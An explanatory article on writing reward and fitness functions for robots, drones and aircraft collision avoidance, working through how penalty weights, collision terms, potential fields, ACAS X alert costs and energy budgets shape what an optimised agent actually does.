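# Writing reward and fitness terms for embodied agents, and how they become proxy objectives

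## Reward functions, fitness functions and their terms

An embodied agent is a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body that senses and acts in a physical or physics-like world. Many engineers now write a rule that gives the agent's behaviour a numerical score, and a computer searches for behaviour that scores highly, so they no longer program each movement. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, the rule is a reward function, and it scores every step. In evolutionary computation, which breeds candidate controllers or bodies by repeated variation and selection, the rule is a fitness function, and it gives one score to a whole trial or lifetime.

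Reward and fitness functions are usually sums of hand-written terms, such as a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for collisions and a small penalty for energy use. The search responds only to that sum, so anything the designer cares about but leaves out affects the result only where another term happens to overlap with it.

### From a single step to a whole policy

In *Shape Your Body*, for example, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a single controller to walk in simulation with up to 50 different robot bodies, including four-legged, six-legged and humanoid robots. The controller receives the joint angles and speeds, the rotation of the trunk and the commanded velocity 50 times a second, and outputs a target position for each motor.

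The state is the full situation at one such instant. The controller's readings are an observation, which omits part of the state, such as the height of the terrain. The action is the set of motor targets, and the policy is the rule that picks actions from observations, here a neural network. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. Here it lasts at most 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, though early in training it also stops when the trunk sinks below 80% of its normal height.

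The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest return on average. Most algorithms discount the sum, which means that they shrink each reward according to how far ahead it lies:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Bohlinger and Peters set γ to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, this means a reward one second ahead counts for about 61% of its full value, and a reward five seconds ahead for about 8%. The choice of γ is partly a matter of tuning. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found that 0.97 helped when a humanoid only had to follow velocity commands, and 0.99 when it had to copy human dance movements.

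Three different things can carry a score, and it is easy to slide from one to another. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, keep them apart with three symbols:

- R scores one step: the state, the action taken in it and the state that followed.
- G scores a trajectory, the full record of one episode. In reinforcement learning it is the return.
- J scores a policy. It is the average of G over all the trajectories that the policy might produce, weighted by how likely each one is.

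Only J determines which of two policies is better, but nobody can observe it directly because a policy meets different circumstances on every run. Testers estimate J by averaging G over many episodes; Bohlinger and Peters use 200 for each robot design. The gap between G and J matters most for rare events. A driving policy that crashes once in a thousand trips will very probably get ten excellent scores in ten test drives.

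Knox and colleagues also sum reward without discounting it. This is the accepted treatment for tasks with a natural end, such as a drive, though nearly all the driving papers they reviewed discount future reward to help the learning algorithm.

In evolutionary work, J is called fitness, and in practice it is often the mean of G over as many trials as the experimenter could run. Control engineers use the same structure with the sign reversed and minimise a cost.

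An evolutionary search needs little besides a fitness score. Bohlinger and Peters compared their own method of improving robot bodies with one such search, differential evolution. The search kept 32 candidate designs and ran for 50 rounds. In each round, it built a challenger to each candidate by combining three other designs picked at random and mixing the result with the candidate. The challenger replaced the candidate only if it scored higher. The score was a neural network's prediction of how well the design would walk, minus a penalty for straying from a reference design, so even this fitness function was a sum of terms.

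The procedure uses only the score for a whole trial, so a fitness function can include quantities known only at the end, such as the total distance covered. However, a poor score doesn't show which moment of the trial went wrong.

### A walking reward with 23 terms

The reward function that Bohlinger and Peters publish for their walking robots is a good specimen of what designers write. Two terms reward the robot for matching its commanded velocity, one for travel across the ground and one for turning. Two more pay a small constant amount for every step on which the episode is still running. The other nineteen are penalties, on such things as tilting, hitting joint limits, jerky commands and slipping feet. Each term measures something, and a weight multiplies the measurement before it enters the sum. The weights also carry a factor for the length of a step, so they can be read as points per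 second. Five of the terms give the flavour, with example values worked out from the published formulas:

| Term | What it measures | Weight | Example, in points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the gap between actual and commanded velocity in m/s | 2.0 | +2.0 for an exact match; +0.74 when 0.5 m/s off |
| Base height | Squared deviation of the trunk from its normal height, in metres | 30 | −0.3 when 10 cm off |
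| Self-collision | Number of collisions between the robot's own parts | 2.0 | −2.0 for one collision |
| Joint torque | Squared motor torque, averaged over the joints | 0.0004 | −0.04 at 10 newton-metres |
| Action rate | Squared change in the action since the last step, averaged over the joints | 3.0 | −0.03 for a change of 0.1 |

The robot gains points for going where it is told at the commanded speed. It loses points for crouching or stretching, knocking its legs together, straining its motors and twitching.

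The weights are no guide to what the designers thought important. Base height has a weight of 30 and velocity tracking a weight of 2, yet a robot that rides 10 cm too low loses only 0.3 points a second, because the error is squared and 0.1 squared is 0.01. The weights determine how much of one term it takes to offset another. One self-collision, for as long as it lasts, cancels all the reward from perfect velocity tracking. Doubling every weight would leave the ranking of policies unchanged, while doubling one would make its term count for more relative to the rest.

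Bohlinger and Peters multiply all nineteen penalties by a factor that rises from zero to one during training, so erratic movement incurs little or no penalty early on. Seo and colleagues ramp up their penalties similarly and report that this makes exploration considerably simpler. Bohlinger and Peters also prevent the sum of all terms, except one of the two constant rewards, from falling below zero. Once the penalties on a given step cancel the tracking reward, further misbehaviour on that step does not reduce the total.

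Seo and colleagues say that reward functions for humanoid robots have often had more than twenty terms, which makes them hard to tune and often brittle. They used fewer than ten: velocity tracking, foot height, a default posture, foot placement, staying upright, smooth commands and a reward for not falling. With these terms, two different humanoids learned in simulation to walk over rough ground while being pushed.

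The exact weights may matter less than the effort spent choosing them suggests. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used one set of weights for every object-handling task it covered, and found that performance was largely insensitive to moderate changes in them and depended more on the variety of starting positions. This is evidence about whether a robot learns its task at all, but it doesn't show how the robot trades one term against another once it has learned.

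### What a term is for

Each term is a measurement multiplied by a number, but designers include terms for different reasons. Some terms represent what the designer wants. Others penalize something the designer wants to limit or prevent. A third group only helps the agent learn, and the designer would remove these terms if the agent could learn without them.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, built a reward from several terms and then removed parts of it to see what each contributed. Their agents are magnetically driven particles, some only about 20 micrometres across, that must navigate channels shaped like blood vessels. The task term is +1 for reaching the target, −1 for leaving the vessel and 0 otherwise. A shaping term adds the distance gained towards the target on each step. There are also two regularisation terms, which favour calm,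 well-behaved motion. One penalises abrupt changes of heading, and the other rewards keeping clear of the walls.

With the task term alone, training rarely settled within 500 rounds, and the policy was usable only on the smallest open map. The shaping term mainly made learning faster. The regularisation terms had only a modest effect on speed, but they made steering about 34% smoother in all four test scenes and increased clearance from obstacles by 2.1% to 2.5%.

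The jobs that terms do can be measured, but designers' labels are a less reliable guide to them. Sun and colleagues classify the −1 for leaving the vessel as a task term, although it penalises an accident. Bohlinger and Peters call all nineteen of their penalties regularisation, including one on motor torque and one on short steps. The torque penalty plausibly stands for energy and wear, while the penalty on short steps expresses a preference about how a robot should walk. *FORGE* (2026), on agile humanoids, rewards the robot for swinging its hands along a set path, even though the hands have almost no effect on the simplified body model used at that stage. The arm swing is rewarded because it gives a later stage of training something close to natural human movement to imitate.

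In *Space Robotics Bench*, Orsula, Geist and colleagues (2025) supply weighted-sum rewards for tasks such as landing a spacecraft or digging up lunar soil without raising too much dust, but warn that handcrafted rewards like these may steer an agent towards solutions its designers already had in mind and away from better ones. Knox and colleagues note that where nobody has written down the real goal, as with driving, it is not always clear which terms define the goal and which only guide the agent towards it.

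The line between pricing and forbidding needs care too. The standard way to discourage something is a penalty, which *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) writes as

r = r⁺ − λψ

where r⁺ is the reward for the task, ψ is the quantity to keep down, such as motor power, and λ is its weight. A penalty in this form is a price, and enough gain in r⁺ will buy any amount of ψ. A designer who wants to rule something out can set the price very high. *Emergent Dexterity* puts a weight of 100 on invalid or unsafe robot states, against 0.01 on fast joint movement. The alternative is a constraint, a limit stated separately from the reward, which gains elsewhere are not meant to buy.

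The true objective is what the designer wants achieved, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the algorithm optimises in its place. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list eight things that a full score would have to cover, including progress, collisions, fuel, vehicle wear and passenger comfort. Miles per collision, which people sometimes calculate from reports to the California vehicle authority, covers two of them.

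### A delivery robot as a worked example

The following robot is an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. It carries a parcel across a busy courtyard to a door, at a steady 1 metre per second. It earns 20 points for arriving, pays 0.1 points for every second that passes and pays c points for every collision. The episode ends when the robot reaches the door, or after 100 seconds if it has not. With no discounting, the return for one trip is

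G = 20A − 0.1T − cN

where A is 1 if the robot arrives and 0 if it does not, T is the length of the trip in seconds and N is the number of collisions.

Two routes lead to the door:

| Route | Time | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, through the crowd | 20 s | 2% |
| Detour, around the edge | 26 s | 0.1% |

For simplicity, suppose that a trip involves at most one collision and that the robot still completes its delivery afterwards. The state is the robot's position, the people around it and the time elapsed. The actions are changes of heading, and for most purposes the policy is a choice of route. Each trip yields a G. The policy's score, J, is the average G over many trips, so J reflects a 2% collision risk as 2%, while the G from a single trip does not.

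Published rewards have much the same structure. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a robot a bonus for success and penalties for collisions and time, each with its own adjustable weight. It also adds penalties on movement and a term for progress. The delivery robot's reward has no progress term. If the robot had to learn to steer from scratch, it would receive only time and collision penalties until it first reached the door by chance, so a designer might well add a small reward for each metre it moves closer to the door.

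The true objective here is to deliver parcels promptly without hurting anyone. A business could roughly estimate the value of a delivery and the cost of a second's delay. The designer still has to choose c, which means deciding how many seconds of delay, at a tenth of a point each, are worth accepting to avoid running into someone.

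## Penalties for collisions and lost separation

The figures for the two routes are enough to show what each value of c leads to. The robot also has a third option: it can stand still until the episode ends, which earns nothing and costs 10 points in time. If nobody walks into a stationary robot, the average returns are:

| Behaviour | Average return |
|---|---|
| Direct route | 20 − 2 − 0.02c = 18 − 0.02c |
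| Detour | 20 − 2.6 − 0.001c = 17.4 − 0.001c |
| Standing still | −10 |

If the collision penalty c is below 0.6 ÷ 0.019, or about 32, the direct route scores higher than the detour, so the delivery robot pushes through the crowd and hits someone on one trip in fifty. If c is above 27,400, standing still scores higher than the detour, so the robot never sets off. Both behaviours are optimal under this reward, so longer training would not correct them.

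The penalty c sets how much delay, or how many undelivered parcels, counts as equal to one collision. The detour adds 6 seconds to each trip and prevents 0.019 collisions a trip, or 316 seconds of delay for each collision prevented. A designer who sets c at 20 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that hitting someone is no worse than arriving 200 seconds late. One who sets c above 27,400 has decided that a collision is worse than leaving a thousand parcels undelivered. The section on testing reward functions applies similar arithmetic to published driving rewards.

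A collision penalty has the advantage that the best route can change with the circumstances. Suppose the courtyard empties in the evening and the risk of collision on the direct route falls to 0.2%. The detour now prevents only one collision in a thousand trips, so it is worth taking only if c is above 600. With c at 100, a robot that can sense the crowd should take the detour at noon and the direct route at night, which is probably what the designer wants.

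The range from 32 to 27,400 applies only to a robot that already steers well. Suppose that early in training the robot collides on half its trips and otherwise does as well as on the detour. Moving then earns 17.4 − 0.5c on average, and standing still is better once the penalty c exceeds about 55. A penalty of 100 therefore works once the robot is trained, but early in training it makes standing still the better choice. A robot that stands still gathers no experience from which to improve.

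### What the penalty attaches to

A conflict is a prediction that two agents will come closer than some safe distance if they carry on as they are. A loss of separation occurs when they actually come that close, even if they never touch. A collision is contact. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) defines a near mid-air collision as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems use this event as their main measure of safety, so the "collision" they measure is a loss of separation.

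The simplest penalty subtracts c once, on contact. Some designers instead penalize every step that contact lasts, or scale the penalty with the force of the contact. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) uses tanh(F/20), where F is the force of the hardest contact. This function rises from 0 towards 1, reaching 0.76 at a force of 20 and 0.96 at 40, in the simulator's units, so increases in force above 40 raise the penalty very little.

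A penalty's written weight can also overstate its effect. In a maze task, Braun and colleagues give contact with an obstacle a weight of 100, then clip each step's reward to between −1 and 2. A step with contact therefore scores at most 3 points less than the best possible step.

All these versions leave the reward flat outside the obstacle, so a robot that misses a pedestrian by a centimetre scores the same as one that misses by a metre. A penalty that grows with closeness separates the two cases and gives the learning algorithm feedback on every trip. If the courtyard robot loses 0.05 points for each second it spends within a metre of somebody, and the direct route involves 12 such seconds and the detour none, the direct route loses 0.6 points. This exactly cancels its gain from saving time, so adding even a tiny collision penalty makes the detour score higher. But the robot also loses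 points for harmless closeness, such as sharing a doorway.

A potential field assigns a closeness penalty to each point in space. Roboticists first used such fields for steering. Each obstacle repels the robot, the goal attracts it, and the robot follows the combined force. In a reward function, the designer subtracts the strength of the repulsive field at the robot's position on each step.

A collision can also end the episode. The agent then loses whatever it would have earned afterwards, so the effective penalty is larger than the stated one. If a collision halfway along either route stopped the delivery, the robot would lose the 20 points for arriving and would switch to the detour at a c of about 13 instead of 32. When most steps deduct points, however, the agent can gain from ending the episode early, as explained in the section on guiding terms.

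### A robot that stopped touching things

Braun and colleagues produced the beginner's problem in simulation. Their task requires a robot arm to press a button on a box in front of it, using any part of its body. The reward at each step is

r = 0.001 × touch + 2.5 × press − 0.2 × collision

The touch term grows as the arm nears the button, and the press term is how far the button has gone down. The collision term applies the tanh formula above to contact with any part of the box other than the button. An arm still learning to reach the button will often knock the box.

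Braun and colleagues aimed to train five policies at once that press a button in different ways. They then raised the collision penalty considerably, though they do not state by how much. Policies trained with Domino, an established method for training varied sets of policies, stopped interacting with the button altogether and earned returns near zero. Braun and colleagues' own method starts with an evolutionary search over whole movements, then uses the best movements found to help train policies. Its returns also fell under the raised penalty, but they stayed much higher than Domino's, and all its policies pressed the button.

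This failure differs from the delivery robot's refusal to move, because standing still is the delivery robot's best option when the penalty is above 27,400. In the button task, pressing the button still gave more reward than keeping away from it, as the second method showed. The reward function ranked the two behaviours correctly, but Domino's training settled on the worse one. A designer who sees a robot freeze therefore needs to check both the size of the penalty and whether training missed a better behaviour. Raising penalties gradually, as Bohlinger and Peters do for their walking robots, addresses the second problem.

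The evidence comes from five training runs per method on one simulated task, but a related effect appeared at the ordinary penalty. When Braun and colleagues tried a method that explores by adding random noise to the policy's parameters, the arm hit the box so often that the final policies tended not to press the button.

### A margin or a higher price

The opposite fault is a robot that passes too close to obstacles. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) compared two remedies, a potential field and a larger collision penalty. A simulated arm had to move its hand past two upright pillars to a target. The policy received the arm's position and speed and the target's position, but no information about the pillars. The pillars drifted by up to 15 millimetres around fixed spots, so the policy could learn roughly where they were but could not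 detect their size. Hao trained all the policies with pillars of radius 30 millimetres, then tested them on pillars with radii of up to 55 millimetres.

The basic reward charged for distance from the target, 0.05 points for each step and 0.2 points for each step spent inside a pillar, and it paid 5 points for arriving. The field added a further charge whenever the hand was level with a pillar and within 80 millimetres of its surface:

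charge = 1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)²

where d is the clearance in millimetres. The charge is 1.5 points a step at the surface, 0.375 at 40 millimetres and zero at 80. A safe success in the table below means reaching the target without entering a pillar at any point.

| Reward | Penalty per step in a pillar | Clearance in training conditions | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 40 mm pillars | Safe success, 55 mm pillars |
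|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No field | 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| No field | 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| No field | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| With field | 0.2 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The four rewards looked about equally safe at the training size and differed only on larger pillars. Without the field, the shortest path that avoids contact also scores best, so the arm learned to pass just clear of the pillars. Multiplying the penalty by 25 made no measurable difference, because the reward outside the pillar was still flat. Multiplying it by 50 helped in some training runs, perhaps because the pillars' drift made passing so close riskier. On the largest pillars, all 30 runs with the field achieved safe success at least half the time, compared with only 2 of the 10 runs with the 50-fold penalty.

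Keeping the margin made paths about 19% longer, and even on the training pillars, nearly 6% of attempts ran out of time before reaching the target. When Hao doubled the weight of the field, 3 of 10 runs never learned to reach the target, much like the arm that did not press the button. The policy also learned a fixed distance for one size of pillar, so the margin shrinks as the pillars grow.

Policies trained without the field still collided in 83% of attempts involving the largest pillars, even when their inputs included the pillars' positions and clearances. Hao suggests that going round may not have been worth it at 0.2 points a step, but the study did not test this.

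In the main experiments, the hand could pass through a pillar and the episode continued. Hao chose this arrangement after preliminary runs in which a collision ended the episode. Under that seemingly stricter rule, the policy trained without the field collapsed to a 100% collision rate. Hao calls this a failure to learn and doesn't trace the cause.

Hao's collision figures come from one simulated task in which contact by the arm was lightly penalized. A penalty larger than 10 might still produce a dependable margin. But the higher penalty produced one so unreliably that there is good reason to write a wanted margin into the reward directly.

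### ACAS X and the price of an alert

As a last defence against mid-air collision, airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb, descend, level off or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over decades. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) noted that the justification for some of the rules had been lost. They proposed that engineers specify a model of how aircraft move and a set of costs, and let a computer work out the advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed this idea into the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X).

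*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the calculation, which divides the possible situations into as many as 10 million states that combine the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. It starts at the moment of potential collision, where the penalties are known, and works backwards. For each earlier state and each possible piece of advice, it adds the penalty for giving that advice to the average penalty of the states that might follow, weighted by their likelihood. The advice with the lowest total for each state goes into a table, where the aircraft looks up its situation once a second.

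Dynamic programming computes the best policy for its model directly instead of learning by trial and error, though the coarseness of the grid limits its precision. If the advice is strange, the cause is the costs or the model rather than poor exploration.

Castle (2014), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, a set of slides for the FAA, lists the following values:

| Event | Value |
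|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | −1 |
| Alert | −0.01 |
| Reversal (changing "climb" to "descend", or the reverse) | −0.01 |
| Strengthening (asking for a faster climb or descent) | −0.009 |
| Clear of conflict | +0.0001 |

With these weights, the penalty for one near collision equals the penalty for a hundred alerts. If the system had to make a single, final decision, an alert would raise the expected reward only if it cut the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. When that chance is 0.8%, even an alert that is certain to work lowers the expected reward. If the reversal penalty is added to the alert penalty, an alert that later changes direction has to reduce the risk by twice as much to be worth issuing. The reward for being clear is a hundredth of the alert penalty, so it can do little more than favour ending an alert sooner when the options are otherwise nearly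 equal.

The system can also wait, so an early alert needs a stronger justification. Suppose that an encounter carries a 3% risk and that alerting now would remove it entirely, for a penalty of 0.01. In nine cases out of ten, the danger would pass by itself within five seconds, and in the tenth a late alert would still work but leave a 2% risk. The expected penalty for waiting is then 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.02), or 0.003, less than a third of the penalty for alerting now. In a simplified version of the system, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that the best policy also does not alert in the last five seconds before a potential collision, presumably because the pilots could no longer react in time and an alert would add the 0.01 penalty without preventing anything.

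Alerts carry a penalty because pilots stop trusting a system that gives too many false alarms. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues) lists the need for an acceptable alert rate, along with sensor noise and slow pilot responses, among the reasons the chance of a near collision cannot fall to zero. Setting this penalty means accepting some extra collision risk in return for fewer interruptions. Reducing it to almost nothing would not remove the risk either, if crews began to ignore the alerts.

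It is unclear whether any version of ACAS X used exactly the values on the slide. Castle presented the system at a safety forum in Brussels in June 2014, which the Flight Safety Foundation reported on, and the slides do not label the values as final. Stroeve reports in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that the published technical standards omit the reward function. The same hundred-to-one ratio appears in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, a teaching example linked to the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*. The example's penalties are 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for each change of advice.

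### Fifteen months of tuning

Holland and colleagues describe how the costs changed over fifteen months and nine versions of the system. They tested each version on millions of simulated encounters and on more than 100,000 real ones in which TCAS had issued an alert. All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, and the first three already alerted less often. On the two measures that the designers had started from, safety and alert rate, the first version was a success. Its behaviour in individual encounters was another matter:

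| Measure, compared with TCAS | First version | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | 65% to 68% fewer |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | 28% fewer |
| All alerts | Fewer | 50% to 59% fewer |
| Risk of near mid-air collision | Substantially lower | 59% lower |

The ranges reflect different figures in different parts of the paper.

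In one encounter, the first version reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The penalties on Castle's later slide show how this can happen. Ten reversals at 0.01 each add up to 0.1, the same as the expected penalty for a 10% chance of a near collision. Each time the estimated positions shift a little, another reversal lowers the expected penalty if it appears to cut the risk by more than one percentage point. The calculation could not account for a crew who hear contradictory orders every two seconds and stop following any of them.

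The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite, which in effect made it a constraint. To reduce disruptive alerts, the team raised the general penalty for alerting and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. The system then tended to start with gentle advice and strengthen it if necessary, so it strengthened its advice 6% more often than TCAS did.

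Forbidding reversals also carries a risk. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller's conflicting instruction. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that reversing the advice to the crew obeying TCAS would have prevented the collision, but the rules at the time did not allow it. ACAS X still permits one reversal, so the infinite penalty matters only in encounters that might need a second reversal.

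The apparent improvement depends on which encounters the testers count. On Castle's slides, a 2014 version of ACAS X alerted in 33% to 39% fewer encounters than TCAS, a smaller reduction than the year before. In simulated encounters designed to be dangerous, Lee and colleagues report an alert rate of 0.42 for ACAS X, about 18% lower than the 0.51 for TCAS. A smaller gap makes sense there because dangerous encounters have fewer needless alerts to remove.

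Much of the search for good penalty values became automatic. Castle describes a loop that tried new settings about every 20 minutes, while analysts reviewed the results weekly and adjusted the search objective. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) applied automated tuning to a collision avoidance system that learns by trial and error, and reported gains in safety.

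Heavy tuning can also fit a system too closely to the simulator. Stroeve compared two ways of allowing for altimeter errors. The usual method adds the errors after a simulation, while the more realistic one lets them affect the advice during the encounter. In encounters with horizontal turns only, the realistic method raised the estimated chance of a near collision by 63% for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, and by under 6% for TCAS. Stroeve suggests that designers may have tuned the costs to a simulation that used the simpler method. ACAS Xa still had a considerably lower underlying risk in most types of encounter. The simulated pilots' responses mattered much more than the choice of system.

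*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that ACAS X is now accepted as an international standard, but TCAS is still the system that regulators require. About 30,000 aircraft worldwide carry TCAS, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (Suchy, 2024).

### Agents that avoid one another

People and other robots react to a robot that is trying to avoid them, and a simulator that leaves this out can make the robot freeze. Suppose that the simulated pedestrians in the courtyard never step aside, as real ones would, so that even on the best route the robot hits someone on a fifth of its trips. Moving then earns about 17.4 − 0.2c, where c is the collision penalty, and standing still is the better policy once c passes 137.

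Two robots that both avoid collisions can block each other. Suppose two identical delivery robots meet at a gate wide enough for one, and every two seconds each either goes or waits. If both go, they collide and each loses c points. If both wait, each loses 0.2 points and they choose again. If they have identical readings and follow the same deterministic policy, they will always make the same choice, so they either collide or wait forever. Raising c can only replace the collision with a standoff, so no value of c fixes the problem.

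Random choice breaks the tie, but slowly. Let q be the chance that a robot goes in any round, and V the further cost it expects from the standoff. Going costs qc on average. Waiting costs 0.2 plus (1 − q)V. At the balance point, where neither robot can do better by changing its own q, both amounts equal V, which gives

q = √(0.2/c)

With a collision penalty c of 100, each robot has about a 4.5% chance of going in each round. The robots wait about 21 seconds on average, and the standoff ends in a collision 2.3% of the time. Raising c a hundredfold, to 10,000, cuts the collision risk about tenfold, to 0.2%, but it also raises the average wait about tenfold, to 220 seconds, which is longer than the episode allows.

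A rule about which robot yields works far better. If the robot that has the other on its right always waits, one robot loses 0.2 points and they don't collide. Agents can also coordinate by communicating. ACAS X exchanges messages with the other aircraft's system so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A designer can also penalize a robot for blocking another, though that adds one more penalty to set correctly.

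Stroeve found that a yielding rule was not always enough to get drones past each other. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also gives remote pilots earlier guidance on how to stay well clear of other traffic. Stroeve simulated pairs of drones crossing at the same height, with a remote pilot who followed this guidance strictly. When the paths met at 90 degrees and both drones flew at 110 knots, the drone giving way swerved left and right three times before it got past, and flew 5.1 kilometres further than planned. When the paths met at 45 degrees, the drones flew on side by side, and the one giving way kept turning towards its course and away again without ever getting past.

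When both drones followed the guidance, they pushed each other away and neither reached its destination. Stroeve calls this a livelock, a term from computer science for processes that keep reacting to each other without finishing their tasks. A faster response from the pilot did not prevent it. Part of the cause was the simulated pilot, who steered back towards the planned course as soon as the guidance allowed. The guidance draws on ACAS Xu's tables of collision costs, and none of the costs on Castle's slide concerns reaching a destination. Progress was left to the pilot, and in this geometry the pilot's turns back to course and the system's avoidance guidance kept undoing each other.

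A faster yielding drone got past the other drone, but flew an extra 10.6 kilometres. In one run with sensor errors and varying delays, the yielding drone turned towards the other and passed behind it, which added only 3.3 kilometres. This counted as a loss of separation, although the drones came no closer than 1.8 kilometres.

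## Budgets for energy, battery charge and time

A drone that flies 5 kilometres further to get past another drone also drains more of its battery. A collision is a single event, but charge and time run down gradually, and what usually matters is the total. Designers write limits on such resources in four ways:

| Form | Example | What the agent must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Lose 1.2 points for each watt-hour (Wh) used | Enough to predict what an action will use |
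| Cap | Use no more than 10 Wh in total | Charge used so far, or charge left |
| Range | Keep the charge between 30% and 80% | Current charge, and the range if it changes |
| Reserve | Land with at least 10% left | Charge left, and the charge needed to get home |

The delivery robot's reward already contains two of these, a penalty of 0.1 points per second and a cap of 100 seconds. *Urban Drone Navigation* (2023) also uses both. Its drone loses 0.001 points on every step. If it reaches the step limit before the target, it loses 10 points, as much as it loses over 10,000 steps.

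The right-hand column matters because a policy can respond only to what it observes. With 22 seconds left, the delivery robot can still finish by the direct route, which takes 20 seconds, but not by the detour, which takes 26. Without a clock, the courtyard looks the same with 22 seconds left as with 80, so the robot has to treat both cases alike. During training, the same choice sometimes earns the 20 points for arriving and sometimes doesn't, because the result depends on the time left, which the robot can't observe.

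### Why a price is not a budget

Suppose a robot with a 10 Wh battery can choose among three jobs, and its reward charges 1.2 points per Wh:

| Job | Value | Energy | Value per Wh | Value minus energy price | The same, if values rise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 Wh | 1.67 | +2.8 | +7.8 |
| B | 6 | 4 Wh | 1.50 | +1.2 | +4.2 |
| C | 5 | 5 Wh | 1.00 | −1.0 | +1.5 |

The robot takes A and B, which use exactly 10 Wh, so the energy penalty seems to enforce the budget. If every job becomes worth 50% more, the value of all three exceeds their penalties, so the robot accepts them all and needs 15 Wh, which it doesn't have. If every job loses half its value instead, none is worth its penalty, and the robot sits idle with a full battery.

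The designer could retune the energy penalty. Any penalty between 1.0 and 1.5 points per Wh works before the rise, and any between 1.5 and 2.25 works after it. But suppose the battery ages and holds only 9 Wh. At the original values, the best choice is then B and C, which use 9 Wh and are worth 11 points in total. No penalty produces that choice, because any penalty low enough to make C worthwhile also makes A worthwhile. The best the designer can do within the 9 Wh limit is to set the penalty between 1.5 and 1.67, so that the robot takes only A, earns 10 points and leaves 3 Wh unused.

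A fixed penalty per unit is the right form when using each unit sets the agent back by the same amount. If the robot could recharge between jobs, and recharging each Wh took 1.2 points' worth of time, it should take all three jobs after the rise.

*A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (2025) provides an example of this kind of retuning. The drone searches farm fields, earning points for each object it finds and losing points for each flight step. For larger fields than in earlier work, the researchers gave the drone more battery and reduced the penalty per step.

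A cap requires the agent to keep count. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to what the agent observes. Leaving out their discounting, the update is

z′ = z − l

where z is the budget left before an action, l is what the action uses and z′ is what remains. While z is at least zero, the agent is scored on its task as usual. Once z falls below zero, a large fixed penalty replaces the task score on every step. In the example, z goes from 10 to 4 to 0 as the robot completes A and B, and job C would take it to −5. A large enough penalty rules C out whether it is worth 5 points or 7.5.

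The penalty is still finite, so strictly it is a very strong deterrent rather than a hard limit, and it applies only when the agent goes over the total. The method aims to keep every run within budget, whereas many constraint methods do so only on average, as the section on constraints explains. Because the budget is the starting value of z, Sootla and colleagues could also randomize it during training and obtain one policy that works for a set of budgets.

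### The drone that does not come home

A drone that inspects a pipeline running straight out from its base might earn 1 point for each new section and use 1% of its battery to fly past a section in either direction. If it turns back after 50 sections, it earns 50 points and lands at base with an empty battery. If it keeps going, it earns 100 points and crashes, so crashing is the better policy when coverage is the only reward term.

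An energy penalty doesn't change which flight scores higher, since both use the whole battery and lose the same number of points. A penalty for running the battery flat works only if it exceeds 50 points, and the designer would have to double it if each section became worth 2 points. If the drone must keep a 10% reserve, it turns back after 45 sections, however many points a section is worth.

*Self-Inspection Method of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Power Plants* (2023) gives an example of a low penalty. Its reward adds 500 points when the drone reaches its target and subtracts 30 if the battery runs out. If we ignore the smaller terms for climbing and distance, continuing toward the target has a higher expected reward than an alternative worth zero whenever the chance of arriving is above 30 ÷ 530, or about 6%. An empty battery just ends the attempt in a simulator, but it would make a real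 drone fall into the power plant.

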